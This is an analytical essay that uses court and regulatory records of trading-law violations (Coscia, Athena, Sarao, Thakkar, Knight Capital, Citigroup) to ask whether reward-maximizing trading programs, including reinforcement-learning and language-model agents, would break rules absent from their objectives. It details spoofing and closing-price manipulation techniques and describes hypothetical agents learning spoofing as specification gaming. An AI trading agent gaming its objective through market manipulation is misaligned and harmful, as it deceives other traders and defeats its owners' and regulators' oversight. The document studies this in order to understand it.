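# Automated trading violations as evidence about optimizers that break unstated rules

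## What is an automated trader optimizing, and which rules does that leave out?

Automated trading means using computer programs to buy and sell financial assets. Under MiFID II, the European Union's main markets law, trading counts as algorithmic if a program sets any detail of an order by itself, such as its price, size or timing. A program that only forwards orders to an exchange does not count, as Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) explains. Trading programs optimize for numerical goals, most often profit or low trading costs. Market law forbids some ways of reaching those goals, such as placing orders to deceive other traders. Regulators in the United States and Europe have punished many firms and traders whose programs broke the law.

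An optimizer is any process that searches for the behaviour that scores highest on a given objective, whether the process is a learning algorithm or people adjusting settings. If the objective leaves out a rule, a capable optimizer may break that rule whenever doing so raises the score. Trading has a long public record that can be used to check this idea. However, some of the punished programs broke the law because their owners built them to, and those cases have to be separated from the rest first.

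### The order book

An exchange keeps an order book for each share or contract, a list of open offers to buy and sell at stated prices. A trader who adds to the list places a limit order, which waits until someone accepts its price. A market order trades immediately at the best price in the book. Modern exchanges process each order as soon as it arrives. They fill orders at the best price first and, at equal prices, the earliest order first. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, calls this scheme price-time priority.

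Suppose other traders' best bid for a share (their highest offer to buy) is €9.99, and their lowest offer to sell is €10.03. A market-making program, which offers both to buy and to sell, bids for 100 shares at €10.00 and offers 100 at €10.02. The gap between the best prices, called the spread, is now two cents, and the point halfway between them, €10.01, is the mid-price.

A pension fund in a hurry sends a market order to sell 100 shares. The program buys them at €10.00 each, which gives it an inventory of 100 shares, and renews its bid. Ten seconds later, someone else buys the 100 shares with a market order at €10.02 each. The program has made €2 and holds no shares again.

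If bad news pushes the mid-price to €9.90 during the ten seconds that the program holds the shares, it is down €10, five times what it earns on a good round trip. The pension fund may even have sold because it had the news first. Economists call this danger adverse selection, and in the standard models that Aldridge reviews, the spread compensates the market maker for it.

The program's main defence is to cancel its €10.00 bid when the news breaks, before anyone can sell to it at the old price. Most orders are cancelled, as Leonard, Haas and Pegden note in *Order and trade data analysis in recent spoofing investigations* (2024), usually for innocent reasons like this one. The most common kind of manipulation also consists of cancelled orders, so it is hard to spot among the innocent ones.

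### Four kinds of trading program

Trading programs differ in how much of their behaviour a person wrote down. The most fully specified ones follow fixed rules. A program that has to buy 60,000 shares might buy 1,000 every six minutes, and anyone who reads the code can work out what it will do next.

In a program with tuned parameters, people write the template but leave some numbers open, such as how wide a spread to quote or how long to keep an order in the book. People, or an automatic search, then try many settings on past data and keep the one that scores best. The search cannot change the template, but it can find a combination of settings that nobody had thought about.

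Reinforcement learning removes most of the template. A learning program, or agent, acts in a real or simulated market, receives a numerical reward after each step, and shifts towards the actions that earned more reward. Training yields a policy, a function that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state of the market. According to *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (2024), Chan and Shelton first applied the method to market making in 2001. Designers choose the reward, the data the agent receives and the actions open to it, but nobody writes the strategy. If those actions include placing and cancelling large orders on both sides of the order book, the agent could learn any sequence of such orders.

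Agents built on language models are a newer type of automated trader. They take in prices, news and instructions as text, store notes on earlier trades, reason in words and issue orders. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) covers 185 studies from this field and its background, 80 of which tested a system's trading decisions in a backtest, a simulation or a live market. The goal is often an English sentence instead of a formula. The model's training text also includes a good deal of law, so a rule missing from the instruction may still influence what the agent does.

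Large firms mostly place learned components inside conventional programs. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by an industry standards body, found that machine learning most often forecasts price or volume, and a rule-based program then uses the forecast to trade. In one of its illustrative cases, reinforcement learning affects trading more directly by adjusting how orders are executed and how a dealer shades its prices to clients. FMSB knew of no generative AI (models that produce text or other content) in direct trading, and of no trading AI without human supervision. It drew on discussions with its own members, who have some interest in describing their systems as under control. But *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, similarly describes adaptive, learning models as common and fully autonomous trading agents as "not widespread". The EU's markets authority,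 ESMA (2026), also refers to "extended use" of AI in algorithmic trading. St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026) reported that institutional traders still did not expect autonomous agents soon in November 2026, and that they pointed to the risk of rogue agents.

The US broker Robinhood (2026) has let small investors connect their own AI agents since May 2026, and more than 150,000 customers have opened accounts for these agents. In September it announced agents inside its own app, running on models from OpenAI and other laboratories. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) puts the number of customers due to get access at about 29 million. Users give instructions in plain English and approve each trade by default, but they can switch the approval off. Robinhood says agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day,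 which includes requests for market data as well as trades.

### The main offences

Spoofing is misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. Layering is spoofing with several orders at different prices. Marking the close is trading near the end of the session to move the closing price, which funds and many contracts rely on. Benchmark manipulation is the broader practice of trading to move a reference price that determines the payout on one's other holdings. In a self-trade, the same firm is both buyer and seller. This can happen by accident when two of a firm's programs trade with each other, but it is a wash trade if the firm does it on purpose to feign activity. Insider trading is trading on important information that the public does not have.

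Tacit collusion is harder to classify. Traders collude tacitly when they keep profits above the competitive level without agreement or communication, for instance because each has learned that undercutting the others only leads them to do the same. Competition law mostly targets agreements, so tacit collusion can harm customers without clearly being an offence.

Other rules govern how firms run trading programs. EU law requires firms to test their trading algorithms and limit what the algorithms can send to the market. A firm can breach those rules through carelessness alone.

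A London case shows what spoofing by a human trader looks like in the order book. In 2022 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its findings against Diego Urra, a bond-futures trader. By the FCA's account, Urra offered 90 Italian government bond futures for sale on 28 June 2016, and some sold at once. He then bid for 444 of the same contract, two price steps below the best bid, where the order was unlikely to trade. Another trader immediately bought the rest of the 90, and Urra cancelled the bid for 444. Leonard and colleagues found one matching episode in the exchange's data. It lasted about twelve seconds, and the mid-price rose by one step after the large bid appeared. Urra and two other traders denied any abuse, arguing among other things that their orders hedged risks from client business, and took the case to a tribunal.

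If Urra had traded in the United States, the first legal question would have been his state of mind. The US Commodity Exchange Act defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or ...". The UK and the EU have no separate spoofing offence. Their Market Abuse Regulation forbids orders that are likely to give a false impression of supply, demand or price, or to hold a price at an artificial level. Lawyers call this approach effects-based, though the authorities need not show that any price moved. The contrast is weaker in practice. Leonard and colleagues observe that an impression of demand is false mainly because the trader did not want the trade, so European investigators also end up asking about purpose. The difference could still decide a case about a program that nobody meant to spoof.

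### An objective, written out

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2022) gives a typical objective for a market-making agent. The agent should maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,W_T-\phi\int_0^T |I_t|\,dt\,\right], \qquad W_t = X_t + I_tP_t .$$

Here $X_t$ is cash at time $t$, $I_t$ is inventory and $P_t$ is the price of the asset, so $W_t$ is total wealth and $W_T$ is wealth at the end of the period. $\phi$ is the penalty per share per unit of time, whether the agent owns the shares or owes them. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible outcomes. The agent should finish with high wealth on average while keeping its inventory small along the way.

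Agents trained on profit alone tend to build up large holdings and gamble on the price, a result that *Market Making with Deep Reinforcement Learning from Limit Order Books* (2023) credits to Spooner and colleagues. Designers responded by penalizing inventory. In *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such a penalty makes profits steadier but lowers them on average. So designers do repair objectives, and accept lower average profits to do it, when the agent's behaviour puts the firm's own money at risk.

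In the earlier round trip, the program made €2 and held 100 shares for ten seconds. If $\phi$ is a tenth of a cent per share per second, holding them costs €1, so the program's score is 1.

Suppose instead that after buying the 100 shares, the program bids for 5,000 more at €9.99, just below the best bid. Other traders take this for real demand, and sellers raise their prices. After four seconds someone buys the program's 100 shares at €10.04, and the program cancels the large bid. Wealth is up by €4 and the inventory charge is 40 cents, so the score is 3.6. The large bid never traded, so it did not itself change cash or inventory. It affected the score only by changing what other traders did.

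Neither term refers to the law, and the objective has no variable for whether an order was sincere or what other traders believed. The inventory charge even slightly favours the wrong behaviour. If someone sold 5,000 shares to the program, the charge would jump to more than €5 a second, so the objective favours cancelling the big bid before it can trade, which is what the US definition of spoofing describes.

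The ban on spoofing is an unstated rule for this program, meaning that it binds the trader but appears nowhere in the program's objective or constraints. Unstated rules are usually public law, as this one is, and the firm's lawyers know it well. A ban on orders above 1,000 shares, written into the code, would be a stated rule and would have stopped this bid.

Other objectives in the field have the same gap. AFM lists low execution cost as a second common goal, alongside short-term profit. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a penalty that adapts during the session to the agent's cash and holdings, a more refined way to account for the same risk. The 2024 review of the field lists some rewards for improving market quality, which come closest to a public interest. But a bonus for a narrow spread, for example, doesn't depend on whether an order misleads anyone.

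A designer could easily add the missing term as a penalty on every cancelled order, but it would fall mostly on innocent orders, including those a market maker withdraws when news breaks. Penalizing only deceptive orders would require a measure of deception, and investigators struggle to establish deception even with the whole record in front of them. Fines reduce wealth, so the law could enter through $W_T$, but only if the fine arrives before $T$. Researchers commonly score a market-making agent over a trading session, while the FCA published its decision on Urra's trades more than six years after he made them.

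### Three origins of a violation

The exchange's log shows that the earlier bid for 5,000 shares arrived, that another order from the same firm traded on the opposite side, and that the bid disappeared. At least three explanations are consistent with this log.

In a designed violation, a person intends the breach and writes it into the program. For example, a programmer might write a routine that places a large bid whenever the program has shares to sell and cancels it once they are gone. In a malfunction, the program or its user fails to do what was meant, and the objective is not served. A coding error might multiply a 50-share order by 100, with a safety check withdrawing the order four seconds later. In an emergent violation, nobody intends the breach, and it arises because it raises the program's score. A learning agent might try large bids at random during training, do better after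 them, and come to place them regularly.

Both FMSB and AFM describe this last possibility for spoofing. In FMSB's hypothetical case about corporate bonds, an agent that maximizes execution quality learns that placing large orders and quickly cancelling them affects its chance of a trade on the other side. AFM describes nearly the same scenario and connects it to specification gaming, the term in AI research for a program that satisfies its objective as written but in a way its designers did not want. Neither passage reports an actual case.

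Three questions help to sort real cases.

| Origin | Does the program contain a part useful only for the violation? | Do documents or testimony show purpose? | Did the violation raise the program's score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed | Usually yes | Often yes | Usually yes |
| Malfunction | No | No; they tend to show surprise | No, except by luck |
| Emergent | No part that anyone wrote for it | No | Yes, and that is why it persists |

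Asking what each part of a trading program is for works best when people wrote the code. In the US prosecution of the trader Michael Coscia, the court could point to software that cancelled his large orders after a set time (sometimes milliseconds), as soon as his small orders had traded, or as soon as any one of the large orders had. It is hard to think of an honest use for that combination. A policy trained by reinforcement learning is harder to read because its behaviour is spread over thousands or millions of numbers. An investigator would need training records that show what the reward was and whether anyone looked at what the agent had learned.

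Documents and testimony can be unreliable too, because traders forget, may lie, and often write cryptic chat messages. Investigators therefore tend to infer purpose from the trading pattern. The FCA's case against Urra relied on the size of the cancelled orders, how rarely they traded, their distance from the best price, and how soon they were cancelled after the small order had filled. Such an inference may be fair for a human trader, provided that the sample is fair too. It fails for a learned policy, because an emergent violation would produce the same pattern without anyone having intended it. The pattern can establish that the orders served to move the price, but not whether a person chose that.

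Asking whether the behaviour raised the score mainly separates malfunctions from the other cases. The test uses the average over the data on which people or an algorithm selected the behaviour, because a faulty program can make money for an afternoon and a learned manipulation can lose money on the day the regulator examines it. Tuned programs are harder to classify. Suppose a search over settings picks an order size and a cancellation delay that together amount to spoofing. As far as anyone can tell from the search, the breach is emergent, but it is designed if the person who built the template included those two settings because of what they could do in combination.

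A breach that no human invented can later acquire a human purpose. This happens when an engineer notices that an agent's profit comes from bids it never fills, understands why, and leaves it running.

### Markets as a source of evidence

Automated trading is one of the few settings that combine a measurable goal, a record of every action and an authority that searches for violations. Arguments about optimizers often fail because the goal is vague, as nobody can say exactly what a manager or a ministry maximizes. A trading program's objective is frequently a formula, and where it isn't, profit is a decent approximation. Its actions are also logged. Leonard and colleagues could find Urra's twelve seconds in the exchange's data more than seven years later, although the FCA's notice gave only the date, the prices and the quantities. Regulators search for breaches and victims complain, and in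 that one investigation the FCA counted 129 occasions of abuse in two months.

The same evidence can mislead about optimizers, because people choose the objective and keep the profits. Market makers added an inventory penalty once their agents' risk-taking threatened the firm. A profitable manipulation gives the firm no such reason to change the objective, or even to find out where the profit comes from. When a program breaks the law for years in this way, the cause may be less the optimization than an owner who was content with the results. An owner who planned the violation also has a strong reason to blame the algorithm.

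## Which violations were written into the program on purpose?

A person who wants a trading program to break the law often has to explain the plan to a programmer or colleague, which leaves emails and witnesses. Designed violations are therefore easier to document than the other kinds. The American cases against Michael Coscia, Athena Capital Research and Navinder Sarao have unusually full records, but the records are not equally strong evidence. A jury heard the evidence against Coscia, and Sarao admitted the facts in a guilty plea. Athena settled and paid without admitting anything.

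### Coscia's two programs

Coscia traded commodity futures, which are standardized contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. He commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, from the programmer Jeremiah Park. He ran them on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) and the Intercontinental Exchange for about ten weeks from August 2011. In 2015 a jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud for the CME trades. It was the first federal conviction for spoofing, and the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the verdict in 2017 (Cleary Gottlieb, *Seventh Circuit Upholds First-Ever Federal Spoofing Conviction*, 2017).

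Judge Ripple described one round trip in copper futures in the appeal court's opinion, *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017). The smallest price step is five units.

1. The program offered five contracts for sale at 32755, above the market price.
2. It placed large bids at 32740, then 32745, then 32750, which made demand appear to be rising.
3. Someone bought the five contracts at 32755, and the large bids disappeared.
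4. The program bid for five contracts at 32750.
5. It offered 184 contracts for sale, first at 32770 and then at 32765, which made supply appear to be growing.
6. Someone sold it five contracts at 32750, and it cancelled the large offers.

The cycle took about two-thirds of a second and earned one price step on each of five contracts. Coscia's programs repeated it tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million using more than 450,000 large orders, or about three dollars per large order. At times the large orders put as much as $50 million at risk.

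Park confirmed that the program cancelled the large orders after a set time, once the small order had traded in full, or once the large orders had begun to trade. A legitimate program could include either of the first two rules. Traders routinely withdraw old quotes, and someone who wants only one trade may cancel the remaining orders after getting it. The third rule is much harder to explain, because it withdraws an order once somebody has started to accept it. The small orders had no such rule. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, asked Coscia in a deposition why he had treated the two differently. "That's just how it was programmed," he replied. At trial he added that cancelling reduced his risk, which he had thought was common sense.

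Park also testified that Coscia had asked for programs that would act "[l]ike a decoy" and "pump [the] market". Park understood this to mean that the large orders should make other traders' algorithms react.

The trading records matched the code. On the CME, 35.61% of Coscia's small orders traded, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. Prosecutors also used data from ICE, although the charges did not cover his trades there. About 52% of his 6,782 small orders there traded, compared with 0.5% of his 24,814 large ones. He accounted for 96% of all cancellations in the exchange's Brent crude oil futures over the two months. John Redman, a compliance director at ICE, testified that traders normally use orders of roughly one size, with one cancellation rate. Coscia used two sizes, with very different cancellation rates. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed in the book for more than a second, compared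 with 65% of the large orders from other high-frequency traders.

Coscia's lawyers argued that the large orders were real because anyone could have traded with them while they were in the order book. They added that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so nothing tangible distinguished Coscia from the others. Ripple rejected both arguments because the offence depends on what the trader intends when placing the order. Some lawful orders are also designed to lapse, such as fill-or-kill orders, which disappear unless someone trades with them immediately. But a trader who places a fill-or-kill order wants the trade, whereas Coscia's large orders disappeared as soon as someone began to trade with them. Ripple wrote of the cancellation rules, "Read together, these parameters clearly indicate an intent to cancel."

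The court also used the code to distinguish an awkward precedent, *CP Stone Fort Holdings*, in which a trial court had refused to infer from later cancellations that a trader never meant the orders to be filled. Judge Ripple wrote that nobody in that case had developed a program to create an illusion of market movement while avoiding trades in the large orders. He still relied on the evidence as a whole and said that no single item necessarily proves spoofing.

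A program sent Coscia's large orders far too fast for him to consider each one. The court inferred his intent from the rules he had commissioned for the program, which specified in advance how every large order would end.

The trial judge sentenced Coscia to 36 months in prison and two years of supervised release. Nobody could reconstruct the losses on thousands of anonymous trades, so the court used his gain as an estimate of the harm. Some victims did describe their losses: $480 in 400 milliseconds at the trading firm Citadel, $10,000 in an hour at Teza Technologies, and probably "low hundreds of thousands of dollars" at XTX Markets.

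This is a designed violation by every part of the test of origin. The programs contained a rule with no evident honest use, the man who wrote them testified to the purpose, and the scheme made money.

### Athena's last two seconds

In October 2014, Athena Capital Research, a small high-frequency trading firm in New York, paid $1 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it had marked the close on the Nasdaq stock exchange from June to December 2009. The SEC (2014) called this its first manipulation case against a high-frequency firm. Athena neither admitted nor denied the findings, and no court has tested them, so the account below is the SEC's.

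Nasdaq sets closing prices in an auction at 4:00 p.m. At 3:50, it begins announcing imbalances, the amounts by which orders to buy at the close exceed orders to sell, or the reverse. Athena's programs responded by placing an order to fill the imbalance in the auction (White & Case, *SEC Announces First-Ever Market Manipulation Case Against High-Frequency Trading Firm*, 2014). They then built up the opposite position in ordinary trading so that the firm would hold nothing after the close.

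Suppose buyers at the close want 10,000 more shares than sellers are offering. Athena enters an order to sell 10,000 shares in the auction and has to buy 10,000 before then. It buys 4,000 at $20.00 in the first few minutes. It buys the other 6,000 in the last two seconds, and because its own demand pushes up the price, it pays $20.03 on average. The auction price follows the market price, which has reached $20.05, and Athena sells all 10,000 shares at that price. It earns five cents on each of the first 4,000 and two cents on each of the rest, or $320. If its buying had left the price at $20.00, it would have earned nothing.

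Athena's staff called the early buying or selling "Meat" and the last-second programs "Gravy". Themis Trading's *Athena* (2014) quotes an email from the SEC's order in which one manager described the desired pattern as grabbing stock at the start, then trading at an average price, then "a crescendo at the end". During the last seconds, Athena accounted for more than 70% of Nasdaq trading in the affected stocks.

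The emails are the strongest part of the SEC's case. Durden's *HFT Firm Athena Engaged In Massive Closing Price Manipulation* (2014), a hostile blog post, reproduces long passages of the order. In August 2008, staff made a spreadsheet titled "gravy [average] move by symbol" of the price movements that an early version of Gravy had caused. The same month, an analyst reported that Gravy had made $5,300 in one day on 33 stocks, and listed the biggest price moves next to the profit. In April 2009, a manager reviewed trading in which Gravy had done only about a quarter of the accumulation, too little to affect the price, and wrote to another manager and the chief technology officer, telling them to "make sure we always do our gravy with enough size." According to the SEC, Athena did nearly 60% of its accumulation in the last two seconds.

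Another email contained a complaint about "extremely poor prices" after trades with "no price impact at all". The complaint makes sense for a trader who is about to sell at the price those purchases help to set, but it would be strange for ordinary buyers, who pay more when their purchases push the price up.

If other traders filled the imbalance first, Athena would get no trade in the auction and would have to keep its shares overnight, which staff called being "stuck", according to the Fordham Journal of Corporate & Financial Law. Athena therefore added programs named Collars, which gave its auction orders priority over competing ones. More than 98% of those orders then traded at least in part, so Gravy could push the price harder.

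Nasdaq once sent an automated warning that it would report suspicious closing orders. Athena's chief technology officer forwarded it to the two managers with the comment, "Let's make sure we don't kill the golden goose." The SEC also found that Athena avoided moving prices too far, partly because it feared attracting regulators' attention.

Nobody has published Athena's total profit from Gravy. The Independent's *High-frequency traders get the gravy, investors eat their dust* reports that the firm put $40 million into the strategy and lost $2 million to $3 million on one day when it backfired. The article also says Athena used Gravy on nearly 13,000 stocks in November 2009. Nasdaq lists only a few thousand stocks, so that figure must count a stock once for each day Athena used Gravy on it.

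Athena said its trading "helped satisfy market demand for liquidity", according to a news report reposted on MQL5. This defence has some merit, because somebody has to take the other side of an imbalance, and a trader who does so has honest reasons to buy or sell close to the end. Coscia's rule for cancelling orders that had begun to trade is harder to explain innocently than anything in the SEC's description of Gravy. The exchange's log would show a firm that offset its auction orders late and in large size. The evidence that the violation was designed comes from the emails, in which staff measured the price impact and asked for more of it.

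### Sarao's commissioned software

Sarao traded from his parents' home in London, mainly in E-mini S&P 500 futures, which are contracts on a leading index of US shares. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing. In the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), he admitted that between January 2009 and April 2014 he placed thousands of orders that he meant to cancel.

One of his programs used what prosecutors call dynamic layering. It typically placed five sell orders at successive prices, with the nearest at least two price steps above the best offer. When the best offer moved, the program moved them all with it, usually within half a second. This kept the orders close enough to the market to look like a crowd of sellers, but too far away to trade. Each was for hundreds of contracts, when the average order was for about seven.

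On 10 March 2014, a block of this kind with a face value of about $140 million stayed in the order book for almost an hour and a half before Sarao cancelled it. Coscia's large orders rarely lasted a second, so a rule against very fast cancellation would have stopped his programs but would not have applied to Sarao's block.

Another program exploited the queue in which the exchange fills orders at the same price. Whenever another trader joined the queue behind Sarao's order, the program enlarged his order by one contract. The exchange then moved his order to the back of the queue, so nobody could trade with it until every order in front had been filled or cancelled.

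Sarao also spoofed by hand. He would place an order for the exchange's maximum of 2,000 contracts, trade on the other side, and cancel the big order, usually within two seconds of placing it.

| Technique | Operated by | Spoof orders | Admitted profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic layering | Program | 19,888 | $9.67 million |
| Back of queue | Program | 2,136 | $1.32 million |
| 2,000-contract orders | Hand | 802 | $1.88 million |

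Sarao's programs brought in about 85% of the $12.9 million he forfeited, but the method also worked without them. His manual orders earned about $2,350 each on average, compared with $486 for each order in the layering program. The manual orders were much larger, so the higher average doesn't show that he was better at spoofing than his software. Automation let him place many more spoof orders, with less attention and less risk that one would be executed.

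The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2015) describes how Sarao got the software, and he admitted those facts when he pleaded guilty. In February 2009 he explained a function to a programmer with the words, "If I am short I want to spoof it", meaning that he wanted to push the market down after selling. He wanted the orders to stay at the back of the queue and cancel automatically when trades occurred at their price. He also wanted to vary their sizes easily, because other traders would notice repeated sizes, "rendering my spoofing pointless".

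The early versions worked badly. Sarao complained that other traders kept hitting his spoof orders and costing him a lot of money. In May he sent a list of faults. One function cancelled an order as soon as a single contract traded, and he wanted to set that number himself. In June he asked a software company for a "cancel if close" function with an adjustable distance, such as one or three prices away. By November he was asking for the code so that he could build new versions. He worked with four programmers in all.

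He also lied about the software. In 2010 he told the German exchange Eurex that he used no program that made his orders less likely to trade. In 2014 he described himself to the UK's FCA as "an old school point and click prop trader". Like the emails, these denials are evidence that he meant to break the rules, since a trader who thought the functions were lawful would have had little reason to hide them.

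### Why the prosecution of Thakkar failed

From autumn 2011, Sarao bought software from Edge Financial Technologies, a Chicago firm founded by Jitesh Thakkar. The CFTC (2018) alleged in a civil complaint that Thakkar and Edge had designed a "Back-of-Book" function for him that kept his spoof orders at the back of the queue. In February 2018, prosecutors charged Thakkar with one count of conspiracy to commit spoofing and two counts of spoofing. According to Bloomberg Law, their theory was that he knew the program was for spoofing and had agreed to that use. They did not accuse him of placing any orders.

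Sarao, who was cooperating with the government, testified at the trial in 2019 but did not say what prosecutors needed. According to Luckbox's *Flash Crash*, he testified that he had never shared his trading strategy with Thakkar or anyone else at Edge. Edge had built the tool to his specifications for $24,000 and took no share of his profits. An employee, not Thakkar, had developed it. The defence argued that the program also had legitimate uses, such as creating custom "fill and kill" orders on exchanges that did not offer them.

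After the government presented its case, the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy for lack of evidence of an agreement between the two men. The jury could not reach a verdict on the spoofing counts. Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019) reports that jurors split ten to two in favour of acquittal and that the government decided not to retry the case.

The divided jury gave no reasons, but a comparison with Coscia's trial suggests why the case was difficult. Both programs had features that kept orders from trading. Coscia was the customer, and the programmer he had told about the purpose testified against him. Thakkar was in the programmer's position, and his customer testified that he had not told Thakkar the purpose. Code can show that somebody wanted orders that would not trade, but not which of the people who handled the specification understood why.

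The civil case lasted longer because a judge refused in September 2019 to decide it in Thakkar's favour without a trial, as Nikolova reported in *Software developer accused of aiding spoofing scheme fails to secure summary judgment*. The CFTC eventually fined Edge and barred it from programming for regulated markets for two years, according to Finance Magnates' *CFTC Fines Illinois Software Firm for Role in Spoofing Futures Markets*.

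Whatever Edge knew, the violation was designed, because Sarao intended the spoofing and ordered software for it. But the case shows how easily the purpose of a task can get lost when it passes from one person to another. Edge received a technical request about queue positions. In a large trading firm, one person may choose the objective, another tune the program and a third review the profits, and a prosecutor could face the same difficulty with each of them.

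### Is the firm the optimizer?

Coscia, Sarao and Athena's managers each used a program to get what they wanted from the market. As far as the records show, none of the programs searched for a strategy. They followed rules that people had chosen, so these cases are mainly evidence about what people will do for money, and much weaker evidence about what a learning algorithm would do if nobody directed it toward manipulation.

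One could object that an optimizer need not be a machine. A firm that tries out programs, measures what each one earns and keeps the profitable ones is also searching for the highest score, and its staff are part of that search. On this view, the violations did come from optimization, and the optimizer was the firm, or in Sarao's case, Sarao and his programmers.

The records give this view a good deal of support. Coscia told the CFTC that he had watched the screen "for years or weeks" and noticed that more trading happened when one side of the book was larger than the other. He then built a program to exploit this pattern. Sarao ran his software, added up what the unwanted trades cost him and asked for changes. Athena recorded Gravy's price impact, increased Gravy's size when the impact was missing, and used Collars to remove the main risk. Engineers would call these adjustments tuning if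 an automatic search had made them.

Gravy may have started innocently. An early version was already running when staff compiled their spreadsheet in August 2008. Perhaps someone wrote it to complete the day's purchases before the auction, and the firm noticed only later that the late trades moved the price in its favour. The emails do not show whether this happened. If so, the manipulation began as a profitable side effect and became a designed violation once managers understood it and asked for more.

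I would still not treat these firms as good stand-ins for a learning algorithm, mainly because the people in them knew the rules.

The ban on manipulation was an unstated rule for the programs, but the people running them knew regulators were watching. Athena's technology chief worried about losing a profitable strategy, and Sarao varied his order sizes and lied to exchanges. They weighed the risk of punishment against the profit. A trader who cares only about money will break a rule when the gain exceeds the expected penalty. An algorithm whose objective includes neither the rule nor the penalty makes no such calculation and has no reason to hide what it does.

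The people also understood why their changes worked. Athena's manager asked for larger orders because they moved the price. A search that receives only profit figures would have to find the same setting by trial and error, and might do so without anyone noticing. The three cases show that manipulation can raise a trading program's profit and that it can take very little code, since Coscia's cancellation rules fit into one sentence. An algorithm could therefore find a reward for manipulation, but we can't tell from these cases whether it would do so unprompted.

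US prosecutors have to prove intent to win a spoofing case, so their convictions would consist of designed violations even if many programs had learned to spoof by themselves. The prominence of designed violations among those convictions therefore doesn't mean that emergent ones are rare.

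## Which violations were malfunctions or accidents?

Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 through a software fault, and Citigroup's London trading company lost $48 million in 2022 after a typing error. Nobody at either firm wanted the trades, whereas Coscia, Sarao and Athena made money from their violations. Regulators punished Knight and Citigroup for weak checks on what their systems could send to the market. Self-trades between a firm's own programs are usually accidents too, but they are harder to call malfunctions because each program may be working as its designers intended.

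### Knight's eighth server

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to decisions made years earlier. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders, known as parent orders, into smaller child orders for the exchanges. A router function named Power Peg had been out of use since 2003 but was still on the servers. Power Peg had relied on a counter that added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter earlier in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg, which then had no way to stop sending child orders after a parent order was complete.

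In July 2012 Knight prepared for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. No procedure required a second person to check, and nobody noticed. A flagged order would therefore start the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

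Between about 8:01 and the market open at 9:30 on 1 August, an internal Knight system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alarms, and staff generally did not read them.

The eighth server then began sending child orders without stopping. If a customer wanted 500 shares, the server bought 500 and went on buying, and Knight had to keep the surplus. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received this information.

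Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Knight had never connected that limit to any control that could block orders, and the monitoring screen did not display the limit. Technicians searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused flagged orders to start Power Peg on those servers too.

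In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. In 37 stocks, it accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty. The SEC (2013) called the case its first under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the orders they send. Knight had also broken the rules on short selling (selling shares one doesn't own), because its router marked short sales as ordinary ones and the firm had not arranged to borrow the shares. The SEC called all these violations willful. In US securities law, a violation is willful if the firm knew what it was doing, even if it didn't know it was breaking a rule.

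### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The order system had one field for the value of a basket of shares and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket worth $444 billion, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

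The trader did not notice the mistake because the system was missing a price. The trader checked the basket's size in a field that multiplies the number of units by the index price. The price feed was down that morning and the system used −1 as the price, so the field displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected for a $58 million sale. Other fields displayed the correct value, but the trader did not look at them.

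The trader then saw a window with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the Bank of England's supervisor of banks and large investment firms, counts 65 of them as hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all without scrolling down. One soft block, a $100 million limit on the whole basket, was meant for this kind of mistake, but without price data it showed only that the basket's value could not be found. A final window showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

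The FCA's figures show how far the basket got.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after starting to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The hard blocks applied to single orders above $2 billion or 200 million shares, so they stopped the largest pieces of the basket and let the rest through. London had no hard limit on a basket's total value, although Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by 15%. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% during the March 2020 market turmoil and never reviewed it.

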